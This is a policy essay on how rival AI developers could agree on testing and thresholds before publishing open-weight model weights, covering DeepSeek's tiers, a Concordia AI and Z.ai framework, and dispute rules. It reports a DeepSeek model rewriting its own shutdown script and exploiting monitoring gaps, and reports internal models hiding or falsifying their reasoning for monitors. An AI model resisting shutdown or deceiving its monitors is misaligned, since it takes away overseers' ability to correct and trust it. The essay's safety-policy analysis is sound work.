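A shared test would begin with the developer telling the other parties, or a neutral body acting for them, that it planned to publish a model and roughly how capable the model was. This notice has to come early enough for testers to do their work, but not so early that the model or its competitors change a lot afterwards. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that ran the outside biology tests on gpt-oss, finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its comparison includes neither model. The agreement should therefore set a date after which only a major release can be added to the list of reference models.

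Tse and colleagues think that audits of open-weight models require access to the weights and the model's internal states, but every extra copy of the weights can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. Testers could instead work on the developer's machines. They could also use a service like Thinking Machines' Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune a model with their own data and training methods while the company keeps the weights. A tester could look for the model's worst-case behavior this way without being able to leak the weights. The developer would need to add a way to inspect the model's internal states and promise not to watch too closely, since it might otherwise learn the secret tests.

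If every developer uses the same test, the results are comparable, but developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A mix of published and secret questions would reduce this problem, but new questions are expensive to write. For one of the gpt-oss tests, OpenAI asked biologists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. This produced 52 good procedures with three questions each, and another 12 experts answered some of the questions to set a human benchmark. The parties to an agreement would need to pay for similar work every time the old questions leaked or became too easy.

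Whoever runs the tests should record exactly which file they tested. OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss that it considered similar to the final one. That was reasonable in its own study, but in an agreement it would let a developer submit one model and publish another. If the tester recorded the file's hash, anyone could compare it with the hash of the published weights. Even a trivial edit changes the hash, so the parties would need a rule about when to repeat the tests. Tse and colleagues suggest repeating them after any material change to the training data or methods, the model's design, its ability to use tools or the way it will be released.

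The report should give the scores, the reference models, the attacker the testers assumed and how much effort they made. It should also list the advice the developer rejected. The gpt-oss model card has an appendix that separates the recommendations OpenAI implemented from those it did not, which is a good format to copy.

The other parties do not need to see every detail of the testing. OpenAI described its malicious fine-tuning only in general terms and kept the resulting weights private, to avoid helping attackers. In a shared scheme, rivals could see the report while the testers kept the questions and the model's answers, which would be the main evidence if a rival contested the result.

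### Who should run the tests

The parties could run a common set of tests on their own models, test each other's models, hire a private evaluator or rely on a government institute.

| Arrangement | Trade secrets | Competition law | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer runs a common suite | Well protected, since the weights stay in-house | Low risk if the parties share only methods and results | Weak | Fast |
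| Rivals test each other | Most exposed | Highest risk | Mixed, since rivals have their own interests | Depends on rivals' goodwill |
| Private evaluator | Protected by contract | Lower risk if the evaluator keeps rivals' plans apart | Depends on who chooses and pays | Fairly fast, if staff are available |
| Government institute | Protected by law, but foreign developers may not trust it | Lower risk, though companies' own deals remain exposed | Strong towards companies, weak towards its own government | Probably slow |

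Trade secrets matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer about to publish its weights has little reason to hide them from a tester. It will care more about keeping its training data, methods and launch date secret. But if the tests lead the developer to withhold the weights, they become valuable secrets that outsiders have already handled. This is another reason to give testers access on the developer's machines.

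Self-testing is quick and cheap, but a developer that wants to publish has a reason not to test too thoroughly. Open weights partly offset this problem, because after release anyone can run the published tests on the same file, and a developer that reported false scores would risk exposure within days. This makes self-testing more credible for open-weight models than for closed ones. However, exposure would not undo the release, and even an honest developer might get lower scores than a more skilful outsider.

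Rival developers have the expertise and the motive to find what a developer missed. Anthropic and OpenAI tried a limited version of rival testing in 2025, when each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's hosted models, and neither had to hand over weights. A rival testing an unreleased open-weight model would learn its launch date and strengths ahead of the market. The rival might exaggerate dangers to delay the launch, or go easy on the developer in the hope of the same treatment. Competition law is also a serious obstacle, because in the United States and the European Union it restricts rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer and from exchanging sensitive commercial plans. A test that delayed a competitor's launch could be seen as doing both.

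A private evaluator can act as an intermediary between the companies and share only the test results. Its independence depends largely on how it is paid. A developer that picks and pays its own tester can pick a more lenient one next time, so the parties should choose the evaluator together and pay it from a common fund. Charitable funding is another option. RAND's *Canary* describes a project that RAND runs with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to develop tests for models before release. A large philanthropic grant provides most of the project's funding, so it does not depend on developers' fees. The supply of qualified testers is probably a tighter limit than funding, especially for biology.

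A government institute can draw on knowledge that private testers lack. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that agencies specialising in particular threats could work with AI institutes and that the two could share what they know. Governments have been slow to use this knowledge to test open-weight models. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended setting criteria for which models needed testing before their weights became widely available. Two years later, Tech Policy Press reports, the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, seemingly in part because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. European law requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate serious risks. The regulator must also keep the burden proportionate, according to RAND's *The Science and Practice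 of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*.

Nationality also complicates testing, because Moonshot is unlikely to give unreleased weights to a British or American agency, and Amazon is unlikely to give them to a Chinese one. As a workable compromise, each developer could run the common test suite itself, and a jointly chosen private evaluator could do the hostile fine-tuning on the developer's machines. Government institutes could give the evaluator secret questions without handling a foreign company's weights.

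## Capability thresholds for withholding weights

Test results only help a release agreement if the parties have decided beforehand which results mean that the weights stay private. That decision is called a capability threshold. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their framework was one attempt to do so, and DeepSeek published another within weeks.

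### Absolute, relative and marginal thresholds

An absolute threshold is based on a dangerous ability and applies regardless of what other models can do. One example is OpenAI's High level in biology, which depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help. A relative threshold depends on how a model compares with a reference model. For instance, a developer might have to run extra checks whenever its model beats the best one that people can already download. A marginal threshold depends on how much harm release would add. To apply it, a developer estimates what attackers could do with the new model and subtracts what they could already do with substitutes such as rival models, search engines or a hosted model whose safeguards they have bypassed.

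Relative and marginal thresholds are easy to confuse because the reference model is usually the most obvious substitute. They give different results when models differ in something other than ability. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was better at hacking than DeepSeek V4-Pro but cost far more to run. If GLM-5.2 were the reference, V4-Pro would rank below it, so a relative threshold would allow its release. But an attacker could make almost 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2, so publishing V4-Pro could still add risk.

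| Case | Absolute threshold | Relative threshold | Marginal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps novices make a known pathogen, and a rival has published one that helps as much | Withhold | Release, perhaps after extra checks | Probably release |
| A model gives the same help, but only closed models match it | Withhold | Extra checks or withhold | Probably withhold |
| A model slightly beats the best open-weight model, and neither is dangerous | Release | Extra checks | Release |
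| A model is weaker than the best open-weight model but runs on a laptop | Release if it lacks the named ability | Release | Depends on how many attackers could not run the larger model |

Developers will argue most about the first case, where a rival has already published a model with the same ability. Under an absolute threshold, a careful company must withhold its model and lose users, while attackers can still download the rival's. An exception for abilities that are already public would be fairer, but it would let the least careful developer set the limit for everyone else.

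Marginal thresholds address the right question, but they are the hardest to apply, because nobody knows how many attackers fail today because they lack a better model. A relative threshold needs only two scores on the same test, but even those are scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. Testers can fill the gap for open-weight reference models by running the models themselves. They usually have to test closed models through hosted access, where safeguards may hide part of what the model can do. If they do, a new open-weight model would look closer to the best closed models than it is, which at least errs towards caution.

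### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek combined relative and absolute thresholds in a policy that it published on 3 December 2026. The document is a 12-page summary on the company's transparency website, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It covers four risk areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
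- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

DeepSeek assesses the risks of hosted access and published weights separately, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A model cleared for DeepSeek's website therefore still needs separate clearance before the company can publish the weights.

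In each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models. It does not use overall benchmark rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre overall could therefore be placed in the strictest tier because of its chemistry or hacking capabilities.

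| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis and strict risk mitigation, consider a staged release and get its ethics committee's approval |
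| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Show through a red-line analysis that there is a sufficient safety margin, record this internally and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek also tests models without the filters that run on its servers. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists this test among the conditions for L2, but 刘 and ChinaTechNews report that it applies to every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish. The broader version makes more sense, because people who download an L1 model don't get the filters either.

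A red line is an outcome that a developer considers unacceptable, and a red-line analysis estimates how close the model comes to it. If an L3 model is not far enough from a red line, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports. DeepSeek could still offer the model through hosted access.

DeepSeek uses the relative tiers to decide how closely to examine a model, and the red lines to decide whether it can publish the weights. This is sensible, because comparing scores takes much less work than a full analysis. The weak point is L1. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes red-line analysis as an additional requirement that begins at L2. If a rival published a model that was past a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one as L1 without analysing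 whether it was past the line too. The slightly weaker model would often add little risk, but the price difference between V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 shows how it could add more.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether DeepSeek had kept to its red lines, which are based mainly on expert judgement and early-stage international discussion. ChinaTechNews reports that there are no fixed numerical limits and that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety margin analysis for L3 models. Future model cards will state which risks the company evaluated and why it published the weights. ChinaTechNews wrongly places the Hangzhou company in Beijing, so details found only in its account deserve some caution.

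Expert judgement is defensible for a company's own policy, since there is no agreed scale for biological risk and an invented number could give false confidence. In an agreement between rivals, though, it would let each company decide that its own margin was sufficient. The parties would need either a number or someone outside the company to make the judgement.

DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people but is not inclined to poses a different risk from one that does so readily. This distinction is much less useful for open weights than for hosted access, because anyone who downloads the model can train the inclination into it. Filters can also hide a model's tendencies. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without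 the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. A safety margin that depends on good behaviour would therefore be small once the weights were public.

So far, DeepSeek has probably not had a model in L3, the strictest tier, at least for hacking. V4-Pro trailed closed models in AISI's hacking tests, which would have made it L1 or L2. How DeepSeek would handle an L3 model that its users and investors wanted it to publish is still unknown. 刘 notes that companies may not strictly enforce their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests.

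### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues sort models by estimated risk instead of rank. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and safety practices. The risk must be broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for versions that other people might make by stripping its safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, where the model has crossed a red line, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw the weights, so hosting platforms and other outsiders have to respond as best they can.

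Four dimensions determine where a model falls:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, for what purpose and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and the model's own behaviour.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards, especially the abilities that decide whether an attack succeeds or fails.
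- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from harm, for example because companies that make DNA screen their orders.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years if defences improved. The framework does not specify whose resilience counts. Weights cross borders, so a developer that considered only its own country's defences would underestimate the harm elsewhere.

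Tse and colleagues recommend a single overall judgement across the four dimensions, not a separate test for each. This is realistic, but two companies could apply the framework to the same model in good faith and put it in different zones. The framework would work better as a checklist for people writing an agreement's thresholds than as the threshold itself.

### Why open-weight thresholds should be lower

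Tse and colleagues argue that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its weights are public. A hosting company's controls can prevent some of the harm, whereas publishing the weights gives the model to everyone at once. They divide users into four groups, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Because skilled users can share the models they modify, the threshold has to be set as if the largest group had the models modified by the most skilled group.

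How much lower the open-weight threshold should be depends on how well hosted safeguards work, and the framework does not give a figure. Suppose a hosted service blocks 90% of harmful attempts, and the same people would make the same attempts with an open-weight model. Ten times as many attempts would get through with the open-weight model, so each would have to be a tenth as dangerous to keep the expected harm the same. If the service blocked only half of the attempts, each would have to be half as dangerous. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between hosted and open-weight models is less clear in practice, since customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's own service. A developer whose hosted safeguards are poor should lower its hosted threshold too.

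Tse and colleagues conclude that risk estimates are less certain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, which is another reason for a lower threshold. An attacker can undo a published model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and can even get the model to write them. Methods for judging whether safeguards will last can also give misleading results.

Testing error can greatly lower the risk score at which a developer can publish a model. Suppose the red line is at 100 on a risk scale, and a developer wants no more than a 5% chance that a model's true risk is above it. If the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points, it can publish models that it scores at up to about 92. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the limit drops to about 75. Better testing would let developers publish more capable models without accepting more risk, so they have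 a selfish reason to pay for it.

Tse and colleagues also suggest that thresholds could rise over time as outsiders find problems in open-weight models. This seems right for problems that someone can fix outside the model, such as a flaw in widely used software. It is less convincing for faults in the model itself, since attackers have no reason to install a corrected version.

The yellow zone is hard to apply to open weights because developers usually manage this middle level of risk with identity checks, filters and monitoring, which they cannot enforce after release. The framework offers alternatives such as access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, or hosted access while the developer considers a full release, roughly as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Approved downloads are the weakest of these, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked. In practice, the developer of a model in the yellow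 zone should not publish its weights yet.

Tse and colleagues take their red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and DeepSeek's policy refers to the same document's red-line categories. This common basis could help if the companies ever negotiated. Tse and colleagues' framework differs from DeepSeek's policy on loss of control. They leave it out of their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they see no substantial evidence that release does so. Concordia AI's shutdown test is some evidence that it does, since the behaviour was more than three times as common without the filters, but it was one test of one model.

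### How a moving reference raises the limit

A relative threshold is flawed because the increases it permits compound over successive releases. Suppose an agreement lets a developer publish a model that is up to 5% better at a dangerous task than the best open-weight model. If a developer publishes one that is exactly 5% better, it becomes the new reference, and the next developer can go 5% beyond that. After six such releases the reference has risen by about 34% (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34), even though every developer has followed the rule.

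A model that scores 34% higher can be far more than 34% more dangerous. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. The table starts with a hypothetical model that completes each step 70% of the time and must complete all 32 without retrying. It shows what happens if each release makes success on a single step 5% more likely than before.

| Release | Reference score | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 32 |
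|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 70% | 0.001% |
| First | 105 | 74% | 0.005% |
| Second | 110 | 77% | 0.03% |
| Third | 116 | 81% | 0.1% |
| Fourth | 122 | 85% | 0.6% |
| Fifth | 128 | 89% | 2.7% |
| Sixth | 134 | 94% | 12.9% |

Each release multiplies the chance of a complete attack by nearly five. The early releases look harmless because the chance is still close to zero after the increase. These figures are only an illustration, since real attackers can retry a failed step and test scores do not convert directly into success rates. But they show why a small gain on a test is a poor guide to how much danger a release adds.

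This is an example of cumulative risk, which builds up from releases that each looked acceptable. With several companies publishing strong models, six releases could take less than a year. If an attack followed, it would be hard to say which developer had gone too far. Because of measurement error, testers might also be unable to tell a 5% gain from none.

DeepSeek's tiers only limit this effect. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so publishing it does not raise the reference. An L2 model can raise the reference, but it must go through a red-line analysis first. Other companies' releases also move DeepSeek's tiers, which is a larger problem. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November may have raised the reference in some risk areas, so an unchanged DeepSeek model could have gone from L2 in October to L1.

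The L3 boundary also moves as closed models improve. Suppose DeepSeek withholds a new model that matches the best closed models at hacking. Six months later, the closed models are better, so the withheld model is now L2 and the rules for releasing it are looser. There is a reasonable argument for relaxing the rules once people can download a stronger model, but a much weaker one when only closed models have improved, because attackers can't download those.

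### What a fixed cap would change

An absolute cap limits the total increase as well as each step. If the parties set the cap at 120 on the scale in the table, the first three releases go ahead and the fourth does not, even though it is only 5% better than the third. The chance of a complete attack in the example stays at about 0.1%.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in abilities has changed the right threshold for release. That is good advice for a single company, but an agreement would also need someone to record all the parties' releases, since no developer can see the total change from its own models. A simple method would be to keep an old reference model on the list permanently, such as the strongest open-weight model from the month the agreement began. Developers would compare each new model with both that model and the latest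 open-weight one, and only a model weaker than both could qualify for the lightest checks. DeepSeek could close the gap in its L1 tier in the same way.

The drawbacks of a fixed cap grow over time. Closed models would continue to improve, so the gap between them and downloadable models would widen in the capped area. Defenders who need to run a model on their own machines would fall further behind attackers who had found a way around a closed model's safeguards. Developers near the cap would have more reason to leave the agreement.

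The parties could allow for this by setting conditions for raising the cap. Under the four-part framework, the natural condition is better resilience. The parties might raise the hacking cap once software companies distribute security fixes faster, or the biology cap once more companies screen DNA orders. They should not raise a cap merely because a company has built a better model, since this would turn the cap back into a moving reference.

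The parties would also need a rule for when a model from outside the agreement exceeds the cap in some risk area. Keeping the cap fixed would penalize the parties without protecting anyone from the outside model. It seems better to raise the cap to that model's measured level, in that risk area only. The testers would have to confirm the level themselves, because a party that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to exaggerate it.

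### Removing the ability instead

Since thresholds apply to separate risk areas, a developer whose model is too good at hacking could try to remove that ability and then publish the weights. DeepSeek's policy includes this option for an L3 model without a sufficient margin. Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

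Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable method. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist hostile fine-tuning far better than models whose developers tried to fix them afterwards, and do just as well on unrelated tasks. But filtering had little effect on gpt-oss.

The main alternative is unlearning, in which the developer tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further. Tse and colleagues cite research in which unlearning hid the knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid some of the best methods. A developer that relied on unlearning could therefore submit a model that passed testing, and users could still recover the ability within hours.

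A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in a prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Researchers also do not yet know which training text produces which ability, or how to reliably find the text to remove in a very large dataset. These problems are easier to manage in biology, where an attacker may depend on obscure facts and laboratory techniques that a developer can identify.

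Hacking is a harder case because, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggested, it depends less on specialised knowledge. A model that programs well and keeps working on a problem for hours may have most of what hacking requires, and no developer will remove those abilities from a product it sells to programmers.

A developer may also want to keep the dangerous ability for trusted customers. Some researchers have tried training models so that selected abilities sit in a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the public weights and keep in its hosted version. This would suit a release agreement well, because the developer could publish the safer model and still profit from the full one. So far they have shown this to work only at small scale.

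### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has applied the idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model whose weights it released in November 2026. Moonshot reported that the model scored 81.0% on its own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version. No independent tester has verified these figures.

How much filtering reduces an attacker's success depends on how they use the model. Filtering lowered the success rate from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the failure rate. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try twice would still succeed about 96% of the time with the filtered version. In an attack with ten steps that all have to work the first time, success would drop from about 37% to 12%. Filtering may therefore do more against long attacks on a defended network, where failures can alert the victim, than against someone searching public code for flaws on a private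 machine.

Moonshot says it aims not to extend the cyber frontier with its open weights. How strict this aim is depends on what counts as the frontier. If it means the best closed models, the aim is easy to meet, because open-weight models trail them in hacking by six or seven months. Moonshot could publish a model much better at hacking than any that people can download today and still meet its aim. If the frontier means the best open-weight model, the aim is a relative threshold that allows no improvement over that model. K3.1 Pro would meet it only if an earlier open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, scored at least 81% on the same test.

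The stricter reading would be a good basis for an agreement. If every developer of strong open-weight models adopted it, no release would raise the reference, and the parties would not have to agree on how dangerous any particular ability was. They could start quickly and negotiate an absolute cap later. One company acting alone would achieve much less, because Moonshot could keep matching stronger releases from its rivals without ever being the first to exceed them.

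Even if everyone joined, the limit would be whatever level open-weight models had reached when the agreement began. GLM-5.3 can already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so the parties would be permanently accepting that ability. The limit could also drift upwards. Testers have usually had months to learn how to get the best out of an old model but only weeks with a new one, so they are likely to underestimate the new one. If each new model were 5% more capable than its tests showed, six releases would raise the true level by about 34%.

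Because Moonshot has published the weights, outsiders can check part of its claim by running K3.1 Pro on their own hacking tests and comparing it with GLM-5.3. They can't check the 90.5% without the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has good reason to keep private. A more useful test would be to fine-tune the public model on hacking material and measure how much work it takes to restore the ability. If a small team could do it in a few days, the filtering would only slow down attackers who lack the skill to do the same. If it cost nearly as much as training a new model, other developers could reasonably treat filtering as an alternative to withholding the weights.

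## Settling disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed

Parties that agree on a threshold can still disagree about whether a particular model has crossed it. The developer will usually want to publish a model it has spent heavily on, and its rivals may gain if it has to wait. The agreement therefore needs a rule for inconclusive evidence and someone to apply it.

### Why honest testers can disagree

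Suppose the parties have agreed to withhold any model that completes a certain hacking task in more than 30% of trials. Testers run 40 trials and the model succeeds in 14 of them, or 35%. A rival says the model has crossed the threshold, but the developer says the testers got a high result by chance. The result is consistent with both claims, because the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 22% to 50%.

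More trials would narrow the interval. If the model kept succeeding 35% of the time, testers would need about 320 trials before the lower end rose above 30%. At AISI's estimate of $46 for one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2, 320 trials would cost about $15,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models. Biology trials cost far more if experts have to mark the answers or volunteers have to work in a laboratory.

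The interval is also valid only if the trials are independent. But the 40 trials might be five attempts at each of eight tasks, and a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the 40 trials give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 16% and 61%.

Relative thresholds are even noisier because both scores are uncertain. If the reference model succeeded in 12 of 40 trials, the new model would be 5 points ahead, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 15 points behind to 25 points ahead. The parties could also disagree about which reference model to use. DeepSeek's reference is the strongest open-weight model "available at the time", which could mean when testing starts or when the weights are released. If a rival released a stronger model between those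 dates, the new model could move into a different tier.

Weak testing is harder to fix, because repeating a poor test only measures the wrong thing more precisely. One side may claim that the testers used poor tools or gave up too early, and the model may have hidden what it can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that the companies' most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Its sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check this. METR (2025) published a template for company safety frameworks with separate headings for the testing team's qualifications and the resources it needs, although METR does not present the template as its own recommendation. Minimum standards for both would let the parties argue about whether the testers met them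 instead of whether they did a good job in general.

Vague wording can put one model on both sides of a threshold. For example, Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model gave 40% without filters and 12% with them. If an agreement set the limit at 30% and did not mention filters, the developer and its critics could both be right. The wording of test reports can cause the same problem. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), which appears to cover the same evaluation, reports that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. DeepSeek and a rival could each quote the finding that supported their side.

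When two competent testers get different results for a dangerous ability, the higher one usually deserves more weight. If one team can get a model to do something, an attacker probably can too, even if another team failed. But always taking the highest score would be unfair to developers, because a score can be high by chance. If a model's true success rate is 25% and five teams each run 40 trials, there is about a 42% chance that at least one team will see 14 or more successes, a rate of at least 35%. A better rule is to take the method that produced the highest score, check that the model had not seen the answers, and run it again with many new trials.

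### Deciding without certainty

The parties have to choose between publishing and withholding even if they cannot tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. There are two possible mistakes. Publishing a model that has crossed causes harm, at an average cost *H*. Withholding one that has not crossed costs *D*, which covers the developer's losses and those of legitimate users who have to wait. If the probability of a crossing is *p*, publishing has an expected cost of *pH* and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. The parties should withhold the weights when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

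*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If harm is 20 times as bad as delay, the parties should withhold the weights when the probability that the model crossed the threshold is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the example of 14 successes in 40 trials, that probability is about 78%, assuming that every success rate was equally likely before the test. So the parties should withhold the weights, even though the result does not prove that the model crossed the threshold.

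The cut-off depends heavily on how much worse the harm would be than the delay. If the harm is only five times as bad, the cut-off rises to 17%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1%. If attackers could do half of the harm anyway with other models, publishing adds only the other half, so the added harm is 10 times as bad as the delay instead of 20, and the cut-off rises to about 9%.

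Nobody can measure these costs well, especially the cost of a rare disaster, but the parties can still agree on a ratio between them for each risk area before any model is in dispute. Agreeing then will be easier than later, because no party will know yet whether it will be the developer or the objector. They should also agree in advance on the starting assumption about success rates. Otherwise a developer could claim that its new model is probably like its last one and use that assumption to outweigh the test results.

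### Who has to prove what

The parties could require the developer to show that its model is below the threshold, in which case the developer passes if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is below about 5%. Or they could require an objector to show that the model is above the threshold, in which case the objector wins if that probability is above 95%. The table applies each rule to the 40-trial example.

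| Successes in 40 trials | Probability that the true rate is above 30% | Developer has to prove its case | Objector has to prove its case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | Below 5% | Publish | Publish |
| 8 to 16 | 9% to 92% | Withhold | Publish |
| 17 or more | Above 95% | Withhold | Withhold |

Between 8 and 16 successes, the outcome depends only on who bears the burden of proof. That should be the developer, partly because of the cost ratio and partly because the developer has the weights, computing power and training records. If an objector had to prove its case, the developer would benefit from weak tests and missing records.

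The developer can also respond to an uncertain result by running more trials. It could publish with up to 49 successes in 200 trials (24.5%) or up to 275 in 1,000 (27.5%), so a developer whose model is safe but fairly close to the threshold can usually show this with more trials.

If the agreement requires proof of safety in general, this rule asks developers to prove a negative, which current tests cannot do. The rule is more reasonable if the developer only has to meet the 5% limit on a specified test, run with a specified level of effort. The parties would then be accepting some risk that the test misses something, and they could tighten the test for later models.

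### Developers that acted on doubt

Developers have sometimes taken precautions without knowing that their models required them. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections against biological and other weapons misuse, but it applied them because it could no longer rule that out. This cost Anthropic relatively little because it could still sell hosted access.

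In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of gpt-oss to allow more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, less than four weeks later. The delay was short and OpenAI set its length alone, so it is weak evidence of how a company would react to a long delay requested by a competitor.

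The more recent cases involve training as well as publication. According to 刘, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time to improve safeguards. Both companies accepted delays that helped their competitors. But both keep their weights private and were responding to problems controlling their own models, so neither was deciding whether to give up control permanently.

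Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the evidence means. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely offer their strongest internal models to the public, even through hosted access. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. These employees can see far more evidence than any outside evaluator, so giving evaluators more access will not, on its own, settle every dispute.

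### Holding the weights while the dispute runs

The release has to wait until the dispute is settled, because the dispute would have no purpose if the developer could publish in the meantime. A temporary hold does much less harm than withholding a model for good, so a lower probability that the threshold has been crossed is enough to justify it. Suppose the 20-to-1 ratio assumed a four-month delay, and a retest could settle the question in two weeks. The harm from delay would be about an eighth as large, and the cut-off would drop from 5% to about 0.6%. Almost any serious doubt would then justify a two-week hold, provided the retest could give a clear answer.

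The developer could still offer hosted access during the hold, if it had cleared the model for that. This would earn some money and provide evidence about what users try to do, but it would not help customers who cannot send their data to someone else's server. Inc. Russia suggests that if DeepSeek withheld its strongest models, those customers could turn to Alibaba, Moonshot and other suppliers. Even a short hold would therefore lose the developer some customers permanently.

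Deadlines limit how long a dispute can delay a release. The parties might allow two weeks for objections, four for a retest and two for an appeal. At the pace of improvement that Mozilla estimates, a model held for two months could still face competitors that handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as it can. The parties could shorten the delay by starting the objection period when the developer gives notice of a release, while the first tests are still running.

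The agreement also has to say what happens when a deadline passes. If the developer could then publish automatically, it would have a reason to delay giving testers what they need, while a rival would have a reason to drag out the argument if the hold simply continued. The fairest rule seems to be that whichever side missed the deadline loses the point in dispute. If the decision-maker is late, the agreement could allow one short extension and then require a decision on the evidence available.

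### Retests, objections and appeals

Developers should be able to ask for a retest, but not to keep only the lowest score. A model whose true success rate is exactly 30% has about a 5.5% chance of scoring 7 or fewer out of 40. If the developer could take the test five times and submit the lowest score, the chance would be about 25%. The testers should therefore combine the results of every valid trial, and the agreement should require the developer to report its own failed attempts. If the developer changes the model between tests, for example by filtering its training data, the testers start again with the new version.

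Making whoever loses an objection pay for the retest could discourage rivals from objecting just to delay a competitor, but it would conflict with the 5% rule. Under that rule, an objection is justified when the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is 5%, and 19 out of 20 objections made at that probability will concern a model that has not crossed it. A loser-pays rule would therefore mostly punish parties for raising doubts that the agreement is meant to encourage.

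The agreement should screen objections by their evidence, for example by requiring an objector to submit a test that the neutral evaluator can repeat or to identify a specific mistake in the original test. Each party could be limited to one objection per model. The evaluator could handle the objections, so that the objecting company never deals with the developer directly or learns more about the developer's launch plans. A company that repeatedly submits tests nobody can reproduce could lose the right to object for a year.

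The developer can appeal a decision to withhold at any time, because the weights are still private and new evidence can change the decision. An objector to a release has to appeal before the developer publishes the weights, because a later appeal could not undo the release. The agreement should therefore include a few days between the decision and the release.

### Who should make the decision

The people who test a model can be different from those who decide what the results mean. A tester can report 14 successes out of 40 without knowing how much a delay would cost. The decision-maker then has to apply the agreed ratio and judge complaints about the test.

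| Decider | Main strength | Main weakness | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Knows the model and can act within days | Answers to the company that wants to publish | First decision, with the power to withhold |
| Outside auditors | Can check the test against a written standard | May depend on the developer for future work | Deciding whether testers followed the procedure |
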